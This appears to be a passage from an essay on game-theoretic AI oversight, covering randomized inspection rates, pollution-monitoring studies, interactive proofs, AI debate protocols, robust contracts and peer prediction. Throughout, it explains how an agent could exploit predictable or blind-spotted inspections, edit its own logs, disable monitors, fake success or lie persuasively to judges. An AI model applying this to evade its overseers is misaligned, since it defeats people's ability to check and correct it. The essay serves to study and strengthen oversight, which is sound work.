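Here x is the first player's mixed strategy, y is the second player's, and V is the first player's average gain. On the left, she commits first and he replies knowing her strategy. On the right, he commits first. The two sides are equal, so a player who mixes correctly loses nothing by revealing her strategy. Without mixing, the left side would be −1 in matching pennies and the right side +1, so whichever player predicted the other would win.

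This common value is her minimax guarantee, the result she can secure even against an opponent who knows her strategy. The guarantee may be modest. In matching pennies it is zero, and a player who chooses by coin toss gives up any chance to exploit her opponent's habits. The guarantee also holds only for the game as written, so it does not protect her against an opponent who can see how her coin lands before he chooses, or who has a move that nobody listed, like the agent who faked success in the bonus example.

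### An inspection game

Suppose an agent gains 10 from a violation that goes undetected and loses 40 from one that an inspector detects. If the overseer inspects each round with probability q, and inspections never miss a violation, the average value of a violation is

10(1 − q) − 40q = 10 − 50q

This is zero when q is 20%, so inspecting a random 20% of rounds is enough to deter the agent, assuming it complies when it has nothing to gain. The overseer needs to know only how much the agent could gain or lose, so she doesn't have to predict when it will be tempted.

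Inspecting every fifth round would take the same amount of work, but the agent would know that the other four rounds were safe from inspection. It would comply only in the fifth and earn 40 per cycle.

A random schedule can also leave free rounds. If the overseer inspects exactly one round in every five, chosen at random, the agent knows after the inspection that the rest of the cycle is safe. That gives it two free rounds per cycle on average, worth 20. The overseer can prevent this by drawing separately for each round, or by waiting until all five pieces of work are in before choosing which to inspect.

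She also reviews real work if she waits until it is in, so there is no artificial test for an AI to recognise. Waiting suits work whose harm she can still prevent or undo after the review.

The overseer also has to keep inspecting when she finds nothing, as will happen if the agent complies. If she is likely to get bored and skip some inspections, an agent that predicts her well will expect this. An inspection rate that she can't easily change is therefore safer than one she can adjust as she goes.

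### Blind spots in a random inspection

If an inspection catches only half of violations, the overseer has to inspect twice as often. In general, the rate she needs is

q = 0.2 / d

where d is the share of violations that an inspection catches. With d at 50%, the rate is 40%.

But an agent that knows which violations inspectors tend to miss will commit those instead of average ones, and choosing at random what to check doesn't prevent this. If inspectors catch the chosen violations only 10% of the time, the formula gives an inspection rate of 200%, which is impossible. Even if the overseer inspects everything, each violation is still worth 10 − 50 × 0.1 = 5 to the agent.

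A larger penalty could compensate. If she inspects every round, the agent would have to lose 90 when caught instead of 40. If she inspects 20% of rounds, it would have to lose 490.

Better inspections may be more practical. Suppose a quick check costs €1 and catches 10% of the violations the agent has chosen, while an expert review costs €10 and catches 80%. Quick checks can't deter the agent even if the overseer checks every piece of work, but expert reviews of a random 25% can, at an average cost of €2.50 per piece. The agent may also know the experts' blind spots, in which case the overseer has the same problem.

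The overseer can also choose the inspector at random. Suppose one inspector always misses security flaws but catches slow code, and another does the reverse. An agent that knows who will inspect its work can choose a violation that inspector will miss. If the overseer picks the inspector by coin toss after the agent submits its work, an inspection catches each kind of flaw half the time, so an inspection rate of 40% is enough. Random selection doesn't help with flaws that both inspectors miss.

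### Why people need dice

People are bad at choosing randomly, which is why Claude Shannon's machine could beat them at a guessing game. The machine scored a point whenever it correctly predicted whether a person would move a lever left or right (Boing Boing, *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953*, 2023). *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (Hagelbarger, 1956) describes a similar machine, built from electrical relays, that played matching pennies against people. A more recent program for the same kind of game beat 27 of 30 volunteers.

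A person could have broken even on average against any of these machines by choosing by coin toss. *Mind Reader*, Satat's student report on a similar program, notes that both sides have an equal chance of winning if their choices are truly random, but that people find it extremely hard to choose randomly.

A common mistake is to avoid repeats. Suppose an overseer inspects 20% of rounds by feel but never two in a row, because that wouldn't seem random. The agent can then misbehave in the round after each inspection with no risk of being caught, gaining an average of 10 every five rounds.

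The overseer therefore has to take her random choices from an outside source, such as dice or a hardware random number generator, and follow the result even when it seems wrong. The agent must not be able to read or influence the draw before it acts, a condition that also matters for the random coins in proof systems. Many computer programs produce "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value, so an agent that knows the calculation and can read that value can work out the inspection schedule.

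### Pollution on unwatched days

To save money, the US Environmental Protection Agency lets many sites measure airborne particles only one day in six, and it publishes the dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution around these sites on monitored and unmonitored days.

Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual legal limit, and almost disappeared when its air had recently been clean. There was no gap around sites that monitored every day, or around monitors that followed the one-in-six schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When a site closed, its gap disappeared, mainly because pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored.

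Individual factories probably didn't arrange all of this themselves. The EPA penalises whole counties, which gives local governments a reason to act, and they have the forecasts and recent measurements to tell when a county is at risk. Zou found that local governments were 10% more likely to issue warnings asking people to drive less and save energy on monitored days. The gaps also tended to be large in counties with many wood product manufacturers, which often have spare capacity and so may be able to shift production between days.

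Sites that monitored one day in three showed no significant gap overall between pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. The inspection game doesn't predict this, since a fixed one-in-three schedule still leaves two days unmonitored. Perhaps cutting pollution every third day is too much trouble. Zou also found signs of gaming at the one-in-three sites that were far from any daily monitor, so more frequent checks may not have eliminated gaming.

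A random schedule would be the obvious remedy, but short-notice checks are difficult because staff have to collect the monitors' filters and analyse them in a laboratory. If the EPA drew the dates in advance and told only local governments, those governments might tell the polluters. Continuous monitors would avoid both problems.

Random timing doesn't help if the party under inspection can switch off the monitor when it expects a bad reading. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 American pollution monitors for signs of strategic shutdowns and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. An AI that can edit its own activity logs poses the same problem.

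### When an inspector's judgment beats chance

Random inspections can waste effort on those who would comply anyway. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). They divided 960 industrial plants into two equal groups and doubled the inspection rate for one, assigning the extra inspections at random. Plants in that group complied only slightly more often.

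The regulator's own inspections were better targeted than the random ones. Inspectors visited half of the plants less than once a year but might visit the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times, and they found more extreme violators than the random inspections did. In a simulation based on a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also concluded that the regulator's information about pollution was poor.

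Inspections may also have had little effect because penalties were uncertain. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) divides the regulator's dealings with each plant into rounds. Officials ended the matter without further action in about 83% of rounds, and in about 70% of those where the last pollution reading was more than five times the limit. Some of those plants may already have fixed the problem. In the inspection game, detecting a violation does not deter the agent if no penalty follows.

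The result from Gujarat is consistent with the minimax theorem, which describes how to guard against the worst opponent. The regulator had some idea which plants were dirty, and a plant can't easily move its pollution to a site that inspectors neglect. An AI that predicts its overseer may be able to save its violations for the kinds of work she rarely checks. She could randomly inspect every kind of work at a minimum rate high enough to deter violations, then use her judgment to add inspections where she suspects a problem.

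### Too few checks to go around

Announcing checks can be better than randomising them if the overseer can make very few. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) argues this using the example of speeding drivers. In the inspection game, suppose the overseer can check only 10 of 100 tasks. If she picks them at random, each violation is worth an expected 10 − 50 × 0.1 = 5 to the agent, so it violates the rules in all 100. If she announces which 10 she will check, it complies in those 10.

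She can do better still by combining the two. If she announces that she will draw all 10 checks at random from one half of the tasks, each of the 50 tasks in that half has a 20% chance of inspection, and the agent complies in all of them. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that, for a similar reason, occasional periods of intense policing can be the best way to minimise crime.

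| | Tasks with compliance, 10 checks | Tasks with compliance, 20 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks across all 100 tasks | 0 | 100 |
| Checks on announced tasks | 10 | 20 |
| Random checks within an announced group | 50 | 100 |

(With 20 checks, the announced group can include all 100 tasks.)

Announced checks work better than checks spread at random across all tasks when the random rate is too low to deter the agent but certain inspection would deter it. Whether this is the case depends on how hard it is to check and how hard it is for the agent to comply. If the agent gained only 4 from an undetected violation, a random rate of about 9% would be enough, and the same 10 checks, spread at random, would deter it on every task. Lazear applies this to school exams, arguing that students who find learning very hard may study nothing if the exam could cover anything, so a school should tell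 them exactly what it will test.

These figures count only the violations the overseer prevents. With 10 random checks across all the tasks, she prevents none but catches 10, which she may be able to correct, and she learns that the agent breaks the rules. With announced checks, she finds 10 compliant tasks and may wrongly conclude that the other 90 are like them. An overseer who is still learning how an AI behaves may therefore prefer random checks even when they are too few to deter it.

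### Where deterrence runs out

The rate needed for deterrence, with inspections that never miss, is

gain / (gain + loss)

If the agent's gain from a violation rises from 10 to 1,000 and its loss if caught stays at 40, the inspection rate needed to deter it rises from 20% to 96%. Few overseers could carefully inspect that much of an AI's work. A larger penalty would lower the rate, but an overseer may not be able to threaten an AI with anything worse than permanent shutdown.

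Some agents may not mind being caught, so they can expect to gain from a violation at any inspection rate below 100%. Penalties can still work during training, because developers can subtract points for detected violations and adjust the model towards higher scores, whether or not it cares about its score. If an undetected violation adds 10 points and a detected one subtracts 40, randomly inspecting more than 20% of outputs makes violations lower the score on average. But this training may also teach the model to commit violations that inspectors miss. After training ends, the threat of punishment doesn't deter an AI that is indifferent to it.

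Random checks are much better at catching repeated violations than single ones. If an overseer inspects 20% of actions, an agent that commits ten violations has only an 11% chance of escaping detection every time, but an agent that commits one has an 80% chance. One violation may be enough if it lets the agent disable its monitors or do irreversible harm, and the overseer may then no longer have the control she needs to penalize it. To keep the chance that such a violation succeeds below 1%, she would have to inspect, before they took effect, more than 99% of the actions that could cause the harm, even if she never missed a violation in those she inspected.

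## Checking answers without predicting who gives them

A random inspection leaves most of an AI's work unexamined, and the overseer may misjudge the part she sees. For some tasks, she can instead use randomness to check a whole answer with much less effort than it took to produce. She doesn't need to know who produced it or how they are likely to behave.

### A test with no blind spots

Computer scientists call this kind of check an interactive proof. A verifier with little computing power questions a prover, which may have unlimited power and may be lying. An honest prover can get a true claim accepted. The check is also sound, meaning a false claim passes only with a small, known probability, whatever the prover does.

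Suppose an AI multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and reports the product C. Repeating the calculation by the usual method takes a billion multiplications. A test devised by the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds takes about 3 million. The overseer tosses 1,000 coins, writes down the results as a list r of ones and zeros, and checks whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

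This always holds if C is correct. If C is wrong, at least one of its rows contains errors. Call the errors in that row e₁ to e₁₀₀₀, with zeros where an entry is right. The test misses them only if

e₁r₁ + e₂r₂ + … + e₁₀₀₀r₁₀₀₀ = 0

We can treat the coin for one nonzero error as the last one tossed. The other coins have already fixed the rest of the sum, and the last coin either adds this error or leaves it out. At most one of these outcomes can make the total zero, so a false product passes a test with probability at most 1/2. It passes 20 separate tests with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. Those 20 tests take 60 million multiplications, 6% as many as repeating the calculation.

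Knowing exactly how the overseer's test works doesn't help the AI, because every false product fails for at least half of the possible lists. The AI can cheat only if it can predict the coin tosses. Suppose the tables have two rows and two columns, and the first row of the true product is 19 and 22. If the AI knows that both coins will come up 1, it can report 24 and 17 instead, since both pairs add up to 41. With the larger tables, an AI that knew all 20 lists in advance could choose 1,000 errors per row and would have only 20 equations to satisfy, so a vast number of false answers would pass. The overseer therefore has to toss her coins after the AI has committed to an answer.

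### When the answer depends on human judgment

Interactive proofs work for much more than arithmetic. In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that a verifier can use them to check answers to any problem in a class called PSPACE. Roughly, these are the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why this result doesn't carry over directly to AI oversight. The result applies only to tasks that someone can write out as an exact computation. Many tasks given to AI depend on human judgment, which nobody can write out that way, so the verifier can only ask a person questions and see what she answers.

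Suppose an AI claims that a lawyer would accept all 1,000 clauses in a contract, but she would reject one. If she reads 20 clauses at random, she will miss that clause 98% of the time. Questioning the AI can't reliably make up for this. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no method with a single prover works for every task of this kind, because some conclusions depend on every human answer being right.

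Their own method works for robust tasks, whose conclusions stay the same when a small share of the human answers change. Suppose a conclusion can survive errors in up to 5% of the answers. An AI that wants to change it must then misreport more than 5% of them, and checking 60 at random will expose at least one false answer about 95% of the time, whether there are 1,000 answers or a million. (The full method also has to confirm that the AI asked the right questions, which is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers.)

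Robustness also protects against a judge's blind spots, as long as they affect few of the questions. But an AI that writes the contract itself may fill it with clauses whose faults the judge tends to miss. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote of several people, though a vote doesn't remove errors that everyone makes.

### Debate between two AI systems

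Another approach adds a second AI that gains by exposing the first one's lies. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

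One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes up to a million. Suppose one debater, Alice, says there are 78,500. The other, Bob, asks how many are in each half of the range. Her two answers must add up to 78,500, so at least one is false. Bob picks a false one, Alice gives counts for the two halves of that range, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check the additions and whether that number is prime.

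Irving and colleagues show that perfect play in such debates could settle any problem in PSPACE. The judge doesn't have to predict either debater, but she relies on Bob to find the false half. If Alice is much more capable than Bob, she may tell lies that he can't refute. Irving and colleagues therefore suggest using the same model for both sides.

### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Even an equally capable opponent may be unable to find the flaw in an argument. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments with human debaters and judges, many on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither knew where the error was. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

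For example, a quick test can show that some 600-digit numbers have prime factors smaller than themselves, but nobody knows a fast way to find those factors. Suppose Alice claims that one of these numbers has none. She picks a dividing point and says that there are no factors below it and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he can't say which without making progress on finding the factors. If the judge checks a small part of Alice's argument, that part will almost certainly be correct.

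Alice doesn't need to predict the judge, or even know where her own error is. An honest argument can look much the same to the judge, since it may also be long and depend on every step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust only arguments that are short enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite a few flaws. To side with the honest debater in their debates, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a step.

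### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids hidden flaws by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater can win with roughly the computing power needed to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

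The method also allows for disagreement among people. Suppose one step in a review of research is to leave out a study because it is badly flawed. Alice estimates the share of people who would agree that it is, say 75%. If Bob objects, the verifier asks people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. The theorem requires that small changes in such shares have only a limited effect on the conclusion. If every share moves by at most one percentage point, the probability of the conclusion can move by at most K points.

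The number of human judgments needed grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. With K at 1, the constants in the published protocol still imply about 20 million judgments of the disputed step. A practical version might need far fewer, since researchers rarely try to keep such constants small in a first proof.

The theorem assumes that both debaters can predict human judgments very accurately, so here an AI's skill at modelling people is required rather than a threat. But the theorem guarantees only that the debate will reach the conclusion people would reach if they checked every step. If they would get a step wrong, the debate will get it wrong too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the judge is wrong about some set of questions.

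Writing everything out may also be impractical. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that the version of an argument that people can check may be far too long for an AI to produce, even if the AI's own reasoning is short.

### Betting on where the flaw is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) goes back to splitting a claim into smaller ones. Alice splits her claim, and Bob estimates the probability that each part is true instead of looking for the flaw. She then picks a part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the part she picked until a person can judge what is left. Alice is rewarded according to how far off Bob's estimates were in the direction she named.

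Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Without finding the flaw, Bob can say that each part is 90% likely to be true and that the whole claim is false. The part Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he will be off by about one point, so she gains very little.

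The paper proves that, on average, a dishonest Alice can't gain more than a small margin against a Bob with somewhat more computing power than she has. How much more depends on how many parts she may use, since each extra part multiplies the bound on Bob's computation by about eight. The protocol is therefore practical only if claims split into a few parts at a time.

Some true arguments also lose, because Bob can give the same estimates for ten true parts and Alice again can't show that he is far off. An honest Alice is sure to win only if she knows the answer to every part and her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion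 needs all ten of its parts to be true, ρ is 10.

The honest prover's guaranteed gain may also be very small. For an argument split three levels deep, it is 1/ρ⁴, on a scale where the final round is worth at most 1. That is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10, so it could take a great many debates to detect the difference in training. An earlier version of the proof had an error in its definition of stability, which three of the authors have since corrected.

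### Mistakes that debaters can learn

Both debate theorems treat the final human judgment as the truth. Modelling asymmetry threatens this premise because the judge's errors may be systematic and the debaters may learn where those errors occur.

Suppose a judge is right about 99% of the steps in a typical argument. If her errors are random, taking the majority of three judgments cuts the error rate from 1% to about 0.03%. But if she always misjudges the same kind of step, asking again doesn't help, and a dishonest Alice can put her one false step there. Bob will point to the false step and lose. Even if he knows the judge as well as Alice does and foresees this, he has no other false step to attack. A judge who is 99% accurate on typical steps could then be wrong in every debate.

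Similarly, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that when AI agents do safety research, training pressure will concentrate their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving and colleagues tested debaters that could try out moves on the judge as often as they liked. The judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from only six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When two debaters, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The judge's errors on random pixels were spread fairly widely across the digits, but the successful lies were concentrated on 8s and 9s. For instance, a 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8.

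So the liar found the judge's blind spots, but the judge still made far fewer mistakes overall, because the honest debater could use the same knowledge of how the judge decided. The liar also had to name its false digit in advance. When it could change that digit during the game, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time. The honest debater could usually find other pixels that helped its case, whereas Bob in the example above has only one false step to point to.

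In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) discusses ways to make debate more resistant to systematic errors, but presents them as only a partial remedy. Irving has also pointed out that debate is a shortcut for a much larger check in which people would examine every branch of an argument. That larger check could also fail if those people are systematically biased.

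### Tests with human and AI judges

Experiments on debate have had mixed results. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), two early studies with human debaters, limited to one or two turns each, found no significant improvement in judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reported better results with longer debates, in which debaters could quote the source text and the judge could respond between turns.

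In 2024, Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about passages that the judges, who were people and weaker models, couldn't read. The judges answered more accurately when the debaters were more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks the same year. When the debaters had no hidden text, the weaker judges were not significantly more accurate with debate than when they answered alone. An honest debater can quote a hidden passage in a way the judge can trust, but there may be no equivalent when the AI's advantage is better reasoning.

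*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also describes a 2024 experiment that trained debaters on the verdicts of an AI judge. The debaters could have learned the judge's weaknesses from this training, yet the judge's accuracy rose by about 4%. When Wen and colleagues trained a single model to win approval, their human evaluators became less accurate. The tasks and judges differed, but the contrast gives some support to the idea that an opponent limits what a model can gain by learning to persuade.

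More recent work with people gives reasons for caution. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier research in which simple oversight methods had seemed to work. The human evaluators had probably done well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that Recchia and colleagues expect to shrink as models improve. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people correct their judgments but did not help weaker AI judges, so results from AI judges may not predict how well people will do.

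### Oversight as a game between unequal players

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models of different strengths play four games, with one side overseeing and the other trying to defeat the oversight. They rated each model in both roles using the Elo system from chess, in which a player with a 400-point lead should win about 91% of the time. They measured general ability by the models' Elo scores on a public leaderboard.

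| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success when 400 points weaker in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The result for debate looks much better than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. More encouragingly, stronger models were better judges in most of the debate tests but no better at misleading judges. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, because stronger attackers were better at writing flawed programs that still passed the ordinary tests, though no better at hiding the flaws.

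These estimates are extrapolations, since the models that Engels and colleagues list span fewer than 300 points. The researchers also told the models to misbehave, and a model with its own reasons for deceiving an overseer might act differently. And general ability does not measure how well each side predicts the other.

The figures in the table already allow for chains of overseers, in which a trusted model helps to secure a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose the overseer has a 600-point advantage in some game against an AI of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability is worth one point in the game to either side. If she faces an AI that is 1,000 points more able, she is 400 points behind and succeeds 9% of the time. In a chain of five steps, each overseer faces an AI only 200 points more able, leads by 400 points and succeeds 91% of the time.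 The chance that all five succeed is

0.91⁵ ≈ 62%

The chain works because the overseer has a 600-point advantage in the game. Without it, she would succeed 0.3% of the time in a single step and less than 0.1% in five. The calculation also assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently, which may be wrong if the models in the chain share blind spots.

Even a high success rate may not be enough if developers have to repeat the process for each new generation of AI. With a 95% success rate per generation, the chance that every generation succeeds falls below half after 14 generations.

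### Which tasks allow these checks

These methods suit tasks that split into small questions that the judge can settle reliably and whose answers don't depend on her opinion. Examples are matrix products and mathematical proofs written in a form that a program can check. With a proof, a person still has to decide whether the formal statement means what she intended.

A judge can check some everyday work this way too. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example in which two AI systems argue about whether a large software change is correct. They narrow the dispute to one function, then to one step, then to which version of a software library the company uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

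Questions of taste are different because the right answer depends on the judge's opinion. If an AI has to say which of two poems a reader will prefer, the reader's verdict is the right answer, and a debater who changes her mind changes that answer too. On questions of value, people may hold mistaken views that no argument will shift. Irving and colleagues thought that someone could reasonably expect debate to work for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it would work for complex moral questions.

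Bowkis and colleagues use the term "fuzzy tasks" for work without clear criteria, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Such work often involves weighing overlapping evidence. Suppose three reports agree on a claim that initially had a 50% chance of being true, and each report is right 80% of the time. If the reports are independent, the claim is 98.5% likely to be true. If all three copied the same source, it is only 80% likely. A judge could check each report separately and find nothing wrong. Bowkis and colleagues say that debate and similar methods have no good solution to this problem.

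Long-run effects are hard to check because the evidence doesn't exist yet. In discussing questions too large to show the judge in full, Irving and colleagues point out that debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Debating a forecast has a similar weakness, since neither debater can show the judge what will happen. Forecasts are also hard to judge when they depend on many uncertain events. An AI could predict that a policy will succeed through a sequence of ten developments, each with a 30% chance. A judge might find every one plausible, but the chance of all ten is about six in a million.

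In doubly-efficient debate, the debaters, Alice and Bob, each supply a random number, and the sum decides what happens at each step, so neither can choose the outcome. But people must be able to confirm the probability of each step. They may be able to do this for a card game, but not for a forecast of a new law's effects over 30 years. An overseer can still use debate to check the data and arithmetic behind such a forecast.

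## Incentives that do not require anticipating the agent

An overseer who can't check an answer step by step can still choose what to reward. The bonus contract failed because the principal designed it around an incomplete list of the agent's actions. Some incentive schemes don't need a complete list, though each relies on something else that the overseer has to get right.

### Paying a share of the result

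In the standard hidden-action model, the principal knows every action the agent could take. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll 2015) assumes instead that she knows only some of his possible actions and can't say how likely any others are. She judges each contract by the lowest average payoff it could give her.

Suppose she knows of a single action, which produces output worth 100 on average and costs the agent 25. She offers him a share a of whatever he produces. The known action would earn him 100a − 25, so he will choose a different one only if it earns him at least that much. Since no action costs him less than nothing, his pay alone must be at least that much too:

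a × output ≥ 100a − 25, so output ≥ 100 − 25/a

She keeps the rest of the output, which is worth at least (1 − a) × (100 − 25/a) to her.

| Agent's share | Output she can be sure of | What she is sure to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 25 | 16.7 |
| 1/2 | 50 | 25 |
| 3/4 | 66.7 | 16.7 |

The best share is one half. In general, it is the square root of the ratio of the known action's cost to its output. This share guarantees her at least 25 on average, whatever else the agent can do and however well he predicts her. In the worst case, he can produce about 50 without effort, which earns him as much as the known action would.

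This protection can cost her money. If the known action were his only productive one, she could pay him 25 for delivering 100 and keep 75, but with a half share she keeps 50.

Carroll proves that no other fixed contract gives a better guarantee. If she instead paid him 50 for any output of at least 60, the known action would still earn him 25. But if he could produce exactly 60 without effort, he would do that and leave her with 10. All she knows about his choice is the least he will accept, and paying him a share turns that into a minimum for her as well.

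Offering the agent a menu of contracts doesn't improve the principal's guarantee. Kambhampati (2022) shows in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* that she can strictly improve it by randomising between contracts with different shares, provided she judges the random choice by its average result in the worst case.

The size of the reward matters less when developers train an AI, because they lose nothing by awarding points. If they awarded 10 points per unit of output and the AI lost 25 points by taking the known action, the formula would guarantee output of at least 97.5. The idea that carries over to training is rewarding the AI in proportion to the whole result instead of for reaching a threshold.

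### When the agent can change the measurement

The guarantee covers only the output that the principal measures. Suppose the agent can make worthless work look as if it were worth 100, at no cost to himself. With a half share, he earns 50 by doing this, compared with 25 for honest work, and the principal gets nothing in return. Paying a share wouldn't have helped in the earlier bonus example either, because the task there either passed inspection or failed. A share of its recorded value would have been another bonus for passing, and faking paid better than hard work at every bonus.

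Some protection remains if she can limit how far the measurement can be wrong. If it can overstate output by at most 20, her guarantee falls from 25 to 5. She needs to know the most he could inflate the figure by, but not how he might do it. An overseer with a blind spot often can't work out that maximum, since work she approves may be worth nothing.

She also has to know roughly what the agent wants besides his pay. Carroll notes that the model doesn't suit an agent who could steal all the output. In the example, no contract guarantees her anything if some unknown action might be worth 75 or more to the agent apart from his pay. An AI with a strong aim of its own could have such an action, and its developers might not know.

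### Limiting choices instead of paying

An overseer may not know what an AI values well enough to reward it. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2014) studies a principal who can't use payments and doesn't know the agent's preferences, but can restrict the agent's decisions. For example, a school relies on a teacher to grade students because she has seen their work, but it doesn't know whether she is too lenient, too harsh or too fond of extreme grades.

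A school can require a teacher to give the top 10% of students an A, the next 15% an A−, and so on. Suppose one student deserves 90 marks and another 60. A lenient teacher wants to give both an A, and a harsh teacher wants to give both a C. If the rules allow exactly one of each, both teachers will give the A to the better student. Frankel calls this aligned delegation, because every type of agent behaves as if she shared the principal's preferences. He proves that such a quota gives the school the best worst-case result if all it knows is that the teacher, like the school, prefers higher grades for better students.

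The school can allow more freedom if it knows more about the possible bias. If the teacher's only possible bias is to grade too high or too low by a constant amount, Frankel shows that the school should fix the class average and let her choose the grades. But with a fixed average of B, a teacher who dislikes extremes could give everyone a B. When decisions come one at a time, a quota can serve the same purpose as a ranking. For example, a supervisor might get a list of bonuses to hand out and be allowed to use each one only once.

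These rules limit bias by giving up some of the agent's information. Under a strict curve, an outstanding class gets the same grades as a weak one. The rules also require the two sides to agree on the order. A developer could prevent an AI from calling every program safe by asking it to rank 100 programs by risk and having experts review the top ten. But an AI trying to get a particular dangerous program through can rank that program last.

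### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

A second AI may help where the overseer can't measure the result and doesn't trust the first AI's ranking. Peer prediction rewards an informant for giving answers that help to predict what other informants will answer. Nobody needs to know which answer is right. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the method to language models. A separate model, which they call the expert, predicts one AI's answer before and after seeing another's. The second AI's score is

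ln P(first AI's answer | second AI's answer) − ln P(first AI's answer)

Suppose two AI systems separately inspect a program that has a 50% chance of being flawed, and each is right 80% of the time. If both are honest, they agree in 68% of cases, so when one reports "flawed", the expert raises its estimate that the other will report the same from 50% to 68%. An honest AI scores ln(0.68/0.5) ≈ 0.31 when the other agrees and ln(0.32/0.5) ≈ −0.45 when it doesn't, for an average of about 0.07. Against an honest partner, an AI that always reports "flawed" scores −0.07 on average, and one that always reports the opposite of what it found scores −0.21.

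So an AI does best by being honest when the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues restate an earlier proof of this for cases where everyone starts with the same expectations. They also prove an approximate version for participants and experts with differing expectations, provided there are enough of both and all come from the same varied population. A lie tailored to one expert's misconceptions then gains the AI little, because the other experts don't share them. This helps against an AI that predicts one overseer very well, but less so if it has learned what nearly everyone gets wrong.

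### Does a wider gap help?

Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to give deceptive answers, then retrained it using peer prediction. The model regained most of its lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well. To produce the training signal, the researchers compared answers from four copies of a model, only one of which they had instructed to deceive.

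They also report that peer prediction resists deception better as the gap in capability between the participants and the expert grows. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5–20 times their size, while peer prediction worked well even when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. As a possible explanation, they compare the expert to a juror. A weaker juror relies more on each witness than a capable one, who can work out much of the case alone. Honest testimony therefore helps the weaker juror more and false testimony does more damage, which makes the scores of honest and lying witnesses easier to tell apart.

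The evidence for this is encouraging but limited. Qiu and colleagues measured the gap by the ratio of the models' sizes, and told most of the deceptive models to deceive. They found a similar trend with a model that Wen and colleagues had trained by ordinary RLHF, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on explicit instructions. But the pattern was less regular in another of their tests, which paired an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model. An expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest copy higher on 54% of questions when the copies were its own size. When they were larger, the figure was 66–80%, but it didn't rise steadily with their size. An expert with 7 billion parameters scored the honest copy higher on 66–81% of questions when the copies were no larger than it was.

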